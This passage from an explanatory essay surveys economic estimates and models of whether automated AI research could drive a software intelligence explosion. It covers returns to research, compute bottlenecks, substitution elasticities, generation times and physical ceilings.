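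Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, which means the research workforce doubled roughly every ten years. If Jones's equation holds with λ = 1, a workforce frozen at its 1971 size would have made chips about a thousand times denser by 2014, instead of about three million times.

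Ideas can get steadily harder to find even when r is well above 1. For chips, the same figures give an r of about 5, because chips doubled about 21 times while the workforce doubled only about four times. Each doubling still took roughly 15 percent more work than the one before.

### Estimates for chess, vision and language

For AI, the returns to software research matter most, because AI systems could improve software without waiting for new factories. The simplest way to estimate r, which Bloom and colleagues used, is

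r = growth rate of the technology / growth rate of research effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats this as a rough method because it assumes that both quantities have been growing exponentially for long enough to settle into a fixed ratio. The paper compares it with three others that fit Jones's equation to the detailed record, two of which allow for random fluctuations.

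Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish, an open-source chess program that developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024, as one of their test cases. They measured how much less computing each version needed to play as well as earlier ones, which avoids having to choose between Elo points and odds. Efficiency mostly rose in small steps, with one large jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. They estimate r, the returns to research, at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so returns for chess programs are probably below the threshold of 1.

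Estimates for other fields are higher. In a 2025 synthesis, Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how quickly the number of researchers grew. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which means an r above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes an estimate for computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for vision and language models with Epoch AI in 2025. The table uses the figures that Tadepalli (2026) collected from all these sources in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

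| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | None | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and the one for language models, the most relevant field, is the highest. But the ranges for chess and vision include values both above and below 1, and all these figures depend on what counts as research effort.

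### Why smooth growth is weak evidence

Research effort on a chess program could mean the handful of people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Bloom and colleagues dropped some cases because of the same problem. For example, they wanted to include the falling price of light, but that depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they saw no way to count all the relevant work.

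Tadepalli's data show how much this choice matters for AI. His central estimate is that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year, which is a growth rate of 0.92 in the natural logarithms used here. All three of the following calculations use that rate. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which gives an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year, which gives 4.4. If the computing power used for experiments also counts as effort, r falls to 0.8.

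Even with the right measure of effort, the effect of effort on performance is hard to estimate, because both have risen smoothly and the record contains few events that could reveal it. Erdil and colleagues propose, as a minimum test, that a measure of effort should explain the record of progress better than an equation with λ set to 0, in which effort makes no difference. Often, no available measure passes. This doesn't show that research is useless, because researchers rarely have data from a field whose workforce suddenly doubled or halved while everything else stayed the same.

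Researchers can also estimate only the ratio of λ to β from smooth growth, not their separate values, which determine how quickly an explosion would speed up. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for gathering experimental evidence.

### How fast AI software improves

Researchers disagree even more about the other half of the ratio. Tadepalli uses four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the growth in staff at the leading companies.

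| What the researchers measured | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that answers graduate-level science questions equally well, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training a language model to the same performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training an image classifier to the same accuracy, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

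A further calculation agrees with the middle two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

The outlier comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of network with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over 11 years. Innovations that help more as training runs get larger contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

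An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Suppose the design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, and a run with 100,000 times as much computing four times as efficient. An estimate based on today's large runs would attribute the whole fourfold gain to the inventors, even though most of it came from buying more chips and researchers without extra chips could not repeat it.

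Davidson accepts that this inflates estimates of r, but thinks the effect is small if companies compare each new model with one from only a year or so before. In his example, a company trains a model in 2025 and another in 2026 with three times as much computing. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 3.3 times as much computing as the new algorithms used. If the company makes the comparison at the 2025 scale, the new algorithms' advantage is 2.5-fold.

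This correction reduces the annual growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.07 to about 0.8. The figures are invented, so the real correction could be smaller or larger. But with estimates of r this close to 1, even a small correction could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

New data from OpenAI have added to the uncertainty. In 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A strong feedback loop might produce this kind of acceleration.

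However, gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. The user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and several larger training runs took effect almost at once. If so, the average pace over the whole period is more informative than the recent slope. Loss also falls when a company uses more computing power, so a steeper decline needn't mean better algorithms.

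Loss can also miss real progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that this loss measures.

### Why rising budgets don't refute acceleration

Some critics argue directly from spending without addressing these difficulties. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares AI investment with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Investment rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gain in models' scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi reasons that if an intelligence explosion were possible, each improvement should take less effort than the last, and concludes that the opposite trend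 refutes the idea.

Using MMLU exaggerates the slowdown, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and the best models were already close to that. More fundamentally, progress can accelerate without improvements getting easier to find. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, each doubling of a technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI systems do the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles how many of them the same chips can run.

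| r | Work needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | AI researchers available, relative to the doubling before | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | Lengthens |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | Stays the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | Shortens |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 2 times | Shortens |

Improvements get more expensive in every row, so rising costs can't show which row describes AI. That depends on how quickly costs rise compared with the supply of researchers. El Louadi also notes that human researchers devised every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025. If so, evidence from those years can't show what happens when better AI enlarges the research workforce, because that feedback had barely begun. Rising budgets are still good evidence against Kurzweil's broader suggestion that technology accelerates by itself, since much of the recent progress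 in AI clearly had to be paid for.

### Why students can't replace Alec Radford

All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always add up to one strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible. If it were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A thousand students might prepare data and run tests much faster than one researcher, but if none of them could come up with the central idea, hiring another thousand wouldn't help. The same would be true of many copies of a mediocre AI system.

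Tadepalli therefore models research as many different tasks, all of which a project needs. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

Extra work on one task makes up only partly for too little work on another. The constant σ (sigma) measures how far it can, from 0, where it can't at all, up to 1. If L people do the human tasks and AI does a share α of all tasks with unlimited speed, research output still has a ceiling:

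ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6. Research can then go at most about six times as fast as with people alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as fast if it can do nine tenths. If σ were 0, these limits would be only 2 and 10 times.

If AI becomes more and more efficient but learns hardly any new tasks, the automated work soon takes almost no time, and the work that people still do limits the speed of the whole project. Greater efficiency then makes little difference. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that activities whose productivity stays the same take up a growing share of costs as everything else gets cheaper.

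Now suppose AI learns task after task without becoming more efficient. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more can never have more than 2,000 researchers' worth of effort. Each new task AI learns spreads the same chips more thinly. In ordinary economic growth, people can build more machines as output rises, but here the stock of chips is fixed, so only greater efficiency can enlarge the AI workforce. Because the workforce is limited and ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows.

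An explosion therefore requires two research returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = growth rate of the ceiling / growth rate of research effort.

The smaller of capability returns and efficiency returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Capability returns of 100 would not make up for efficiency returns of 0.9. Tadepalli requires only that the human share of research shrink fast enough, and it never reaches zero, whereas Eth and Davidson assume that AI has taken over all research.

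### How Tadepalli measures the two returns

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth by averaging the four growth rates in the earlier table, giving half the weight to the cost of running models and a sixth to each of the others. Emphasizing running costs is an advantage because they determine how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Dividing the average, 0.92, by growth in research staff of 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress going at a constant rate.

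No public list of AI research tasks records which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. It also assumes that the number of working hours in long tasks falls off according to a fixed mathematical rule, the Pareto distribution. Fitted to METR's tasks, this rule implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45.

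This figure is weakly supported. METR has measured human completion times for 96 of the tasks, but the fitted rule depends on only the 15 that take longer than four hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours, while research projects can take months. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead has almost the same effect, and nobody has measured σ for AI research. Both changes together would reduce the returns to about 0.5.

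To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95 percent of simulations | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

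The median for capability is well below the central estimate because much of the range for σ and for the rule about long tasks lies below the central values. An explosion happened in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7 percent the reverse happened. Neither improved fast enough in the remaining 7 percent.

The 49 percent figure is the share of simulations above the threshold, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different share, and all the simulations use the same model.

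Efficiency was the smaller of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that it is the more likely obstacle. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

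The central estimate of 1.07 also depends on how much weight the outlier from Gundlach and colleagues deserves. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the other three would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower them to 0.1. The two parts of the ratio also cover different periods, since the data on running costs span only April 2024 to November 2025.

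The model only partly solves the problem of the first-year students. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI system that chooses research directions brilliantly is equivalent to one that chooses them adequately at low cost. If AI developed much better research judgment than any person, the model would represent this only as a gain in efficiency. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

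### Whether a million agents help

Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, but their value depends on λ, which measures how much extra effort helps. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help very little with the hardest problems.

Naam looked at experiments in which groups of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked in parallel. Larger groups solved many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrank quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. Extrapolated to a billion agents, the gains are orders of magnitude smaller than models of an intelligence explosion assume. Naam, who had already argued in September that the feedback loop was too weak, admits that there are few experiments.

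Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes a less pessimistic result from Ord. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well, but by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. If the pattern held, a million agents would be worth about 700 to 16,000 times as much as one. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, since that would have made an explosion less likely.

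The disagreement affects every estimate of r in this section, because they all come from research done mainly by people. If λ is half as large for AI agents as for human researchers and β stays the same, r is halved too. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would then fall from 1.89 to about 0.95. If λ keeps falling as the number of agents grows, as Naam's reading of the experiments suggests, r keeps falling too.

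However, a group of agents working on one problem is a harsh test. An AI company has many separate questions to investigate, and agents get in each other's way less when they work on different ones. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is also some evidence for large groups, since many observers credit it to a swarm of agents. But we can't tell from one success how well a smaller group would have done.

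Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing will bring more and more repetition and wasted work, and revives Allen and Greaves's complexity brake to explain why. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion eventually, but argues that the usual estimates can't show when. These estimates track how quickly research effort grows, but not how quickly people and machines learn to use more of it at once.

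### The feedback with people still involved

Estimates of r concern a future in which AI does the research, but economists can also ask whether the present mixture of people and AI already sustains its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour or computing. In their basic model, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further algorithms faster. Progress accelerates if

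(effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > β,

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in its cause. A weak link anywhere in the loop can therefore stop the acceleration. For example, with β at 0.5, a 1 percent gain in efficiency must speed up research by more than half a percent.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, to meet this condition, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, but a self-sustaining acceleration would need it to be about 4 times as productive.

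This is evidence that the loop was not yet strong enough, but it doesn't contradict an r above 1, because people still do part of the work and slow down the rest. The gain per point also seems to be rising. In a July staff note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic research the most uncertain link.

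Even a strong loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. AI could become very good at making algorithms more efficient while its other abilities improved much more slowly. The loop could also stall if research depended on kinds of algorithmic improvement that AI had not mastered.

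AI companies could reduce many of these uncertainties by publishing data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is split between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Davidson wants the companies to also test new algorithms at the previous year's scale, so that outsiders can separate the gains from better software from those due to bigger training runs.

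## How computing power, waiting time and physical limits hold back the feedback

An r above 1 is not enough for acceleration if research also needs something that AI systems can't make more of. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power is the resource most likely to run short. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses for a company's chips: running AI researchers, testing ideas in experiments, and training the next model. If the stock of chips is fixed, using more for one purpose leaves fewer for the others.

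### Nine months of thinking and one of waiting

Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine for thinking and programming and one for waiting while experiments run. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would still have to wait a month for the experiments, so the limit is ten times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

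overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k),

where w is the share of the work that can't go faster and k is the speed-up of the rest.

The company could get past this limit if its abundant researchers found ways to work with fewer experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as lorries can for trains, and complements if it can't, as with lorries and drivers. They usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Tadepalli's σ measured substitution between different research tasks, while here σ measures it between researchers and computing power.

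If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on the pace of progress that even an unlimited number of researchers could not exceed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for several values of σ, giving researchers and computing equal weight.

| σ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
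| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The first row repeats the waiting example, but with half of the work waiting for experiments instead of a tenth. Economists' estimates for other industries mostly lie between about 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI had used a figure of 0.7 from US manufacturing to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon fizzle out.

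### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself and worked out how σ changes the condition for acceleration. As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. There are three cases.

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1.
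- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by the weight of researchers in the work. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. Whether σ is above or below 1 could therefore matter more than the exact value of r.

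One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, uses figures on staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee, and they did. For every 1 percent that wages rose relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6 percent. That gives a σ of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

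The second estimate replaces computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if researchers can't replace large experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

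The data can't settle which version is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, though they describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results.

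### Smaller experiments and better researchers

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers need experiments, not computing power itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Eth and Davidson give the example of a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If better algorithms let researchers train such a model on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could experiment on models of that size. If the numbers of researchers and useful experiments both grow in proportion to efficiency, neither limits the other, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, whatever the value of σ.

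This reply fails if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments close in size to the largest models, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments researchers could run fell over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on the number of near-frontier experiments alone. But the total supply of computing power grew fast throughout that period, so even the small experiments got bigger every year, which wouldn't happen in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

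Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, it is easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger scale than to predict which of several new designs will perform best at that scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a University of Chicago team's review of past advances and its own small tests. The team found that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from small versions, and that researchers had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate them. This agrees with Gundlach's finding that most of the measured gains in efficiency came from innovations that help more at larger scales.

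Better researchers may also get more out of each experiment by finding bugs before a run starts, choosing more informative tests, and stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. The economic estimates of σ come from adding more workers, not cleverer ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, a ceiling of two or four times for unlimited superhuman researchers is hard to believe.

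For these reasons Forethought puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. Limited computing power would then hardly slow the early stages of an explosion, but could well stop it once the AI workforce was several orders of magnitude larger than the human one. The article gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware, which makes an explosion uncertain rather than probable.

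### The time each round takes

Even with enough computing power, the feedback takes time, because a better model can't contribute to research until it is finished. The time from one version to its improved successor is called the generation time.

The "speed explosion" described earlier, in which infinitely many doublings take four years in total, is a simplified version of the model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when human computer scientists do the work, and that halving takes two years once machines have doubled the research community. With c for the size of that community and x for the computing a dollar buys, both starting at 1, his equations are

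dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The constant A is set so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1. R is annual spending on machines, and an R of 1 would buy a second research community in the first year. The community becomes infinite after roughly 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21½ years if it is 0.01, so even a hundredfold cut in spending only delays the infinity. Solomonoff warned that an infinity like this usually means the equations have stopped being valid. In the 11-year case, which he thought would require spending about $10 million a year, he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold.

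In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumptions that still lead to infinite growth. In his model, computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential, as in Kurzweil's first equation. If power grows as the square of knowledge, growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Power could grow this way if the number of computers and the speed of each both grew in proportion to knowledge. The result surprised Moravec, who had expected growth in that range to be tame.

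Adding up the generation times gives the same threshold. In the table, the first generation takes two years, and each later one takes less time in proportion to the speed of its machines.

| Speed of the machines | Generation times in years | Time for infinitely many generations |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every generation | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... | 4 years |
| Grows as the square of the generation's number | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.125, ... | 3.3 years |
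| Grows in proportion to the generation's number | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, ... | Infinite |
| Doubles, but no generation takes under three months | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, ... | Infinite |

In the third row, the generation time falls towards zero. A hundred generations take a little over ten years, but the total time still grows without limit as generations are added. Falling generation times are therefore not enough for singular growth.

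### Ord's condition for singular growth

Ord turned this into a general theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain in A that it produces. A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if,

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite

and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... is infinite.

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The second means that the total gain grows without limit, although each gain may be smaller than the one before. Both conditions are necessary, even if one is met by a wide margin.

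Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A² to it. If every round takes a year, A rises to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion. The percentage growth rate rises every year, but A is always finite because only finitely many rounds have happened by any date. Now suppose each round adds just 1 but takes half as long as the last. If the first round takes a year, A is infinite after two years. Singular growth therefore depends much more on how fast the rounds get shorter than on how large the gains are.

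Most models leave this out because they treat the feedback as continuous. The continuous version of the first example, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after six months. The earlier calculation in which infinitely many doublings took 41 months also used a continuous equation. Such an equation describes a real process only while each round is much shorter than the doubling time.

Kurzweil favoured the A log A equation, which produces doubly exponential growth that never reaches infinity, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In continuous models, this equation is very close to the boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that squaring the logarithm is enough to make growth reach infinity. An equation with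 A raised to the power 1.1 also reaches infinity, at time 10 in his units, and one with the power 1.01 does so at time 100.

Ord's theorem makes Kurzweil's preference more plausible than those equations suggest. If generation times can't shrink to zero, growth can be super-exponential but can't become infinite in finite time, whatever formula it follows. However, this supports only the idea that Kurzweil's curve stays finite. Doubly exponential growth still requires the gains to keep increasing relative to A, and computing per dollar has shown no sign of that since 2001.

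It also follows from the theorem that no record of progress, however long, can show whether growth will be singular. Whether an infinite sum is finite depends only on its later terms, so changing the first hundred makes no difference. Suppose A grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points. A then grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite, though the first three months might look like the start of a hyperbola. To conclude anything about singular growth, researchers also need reasons to think the pattern will continue, such as evidence about how far the generation time can fall. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report the generation time, especially for the two main stages of training.

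### How short a round can get

The feedback loops in AI research vary greatly in length. Ord expects the slowest to take decades, for example if AI had to help develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print today's most advanced chips. Improving the main stage of training takes months. The fastest loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

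The fast loops change only a small part of the system. A model that keeps redesigning its scaffold will probably run out of useful changes soon if the model itself stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, also stresses the difference between getting better at tasks and getting better at making improvements. If a fixed procedure keeps producing better agents, their scores may rise with every round while the procedure itself gets no better, so the loop can be very fast without speeding up later gains.

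Training runs are therefore the more important delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading model's training run at about three months and the gap between major releases at one to two years. It argues that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. It estimates that AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled if no retraining were needed, and six times with retraining, because one doubling goes into halving the training time.

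The delay is longer if automation comes suddenly, before companies have had reason to shorten their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity after about 5 months if every improvement takes effect immediately. If the company has to retrain its models, it takes 10 months when the first training run lasts 30 days and 16 months when it lasts 100 days.

All these results depend on the assumption that training can get shorter without limit. Ten halvings would reduce a three-month run to about two hours, and twenty would reduce it to about seven seconds. Long before that, a company would reach steps it couldn't split among more chips, and it would still have to test each model. Forethought notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training doesn't divide well among chips. Its argument supports the first few halvings, which could be enough for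 a dramatic acceleration, but not an endless series.

### From explosion to plateau

Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the last. The first seven generations then take 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.0 and 1.4 months. After about three years, A has grown 128-fold and the next generation would take about a month. If generations kept shortening at this rate, A would become infinite about three months later. If instead no generation can take less than a month, A grows eightfold in those three months and continues to double every month. A still grows about 4,000-fold a year, but this growth is exponential and no longer accelerates beyond that rate.

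Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow this path, in four phases. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster, at machine speed. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens into an S. The third phase requires each round to improve A by a constant percentage. If each round added only a constant amount, growth in that phase would be linear.

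On this account, premise 5 would be true for a while and then false. That period could still be very important, because progress would stay fast after it stopped accelerating. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress at the human pace every year.

### Where the ceiling might be

Physics sets the upper limit on computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10^42 calculations per second, which he estimated was 10^16 times the capacity of all human brains together. Reaching that limit from the top speed of a current graphics card would take about 88 doublings, or more than a century at the rate hardware has improved since 2000. His limit for the whole universe was about 10^90 calculations per second, but an expanding civilisation can't use distant matter until it reaches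 it. Ord notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and at best cubic, because the reachable volume grows as the cube of the time spent travelling. Cubic growth eventually falls behind any exponential growth.

AI systems might stop improving far below these limits because of how people build them. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design running on the same hardware. Switching to another kind of chip or algorithm could remove such a ceiling, but the switch might itself be a very long round.

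Nobody knows how much AI software can improve. Forethought assumes that its efficiency could increase by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has automated AI research. Eth and Davidson argue that the limit is high because humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect that training the first AI system able to automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computing than a human brain performs while a person grows up, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

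Training data could be another limit, because today's models learn from people's work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines two versions of this problem. The first is that companies now improve their data by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI surpasses the best experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. The second is that new techniques lack the millions of tutorials and programs that taught models the old ones. An AI system might therefore match people at today's methods but fall behind them again at methods it has just invented.

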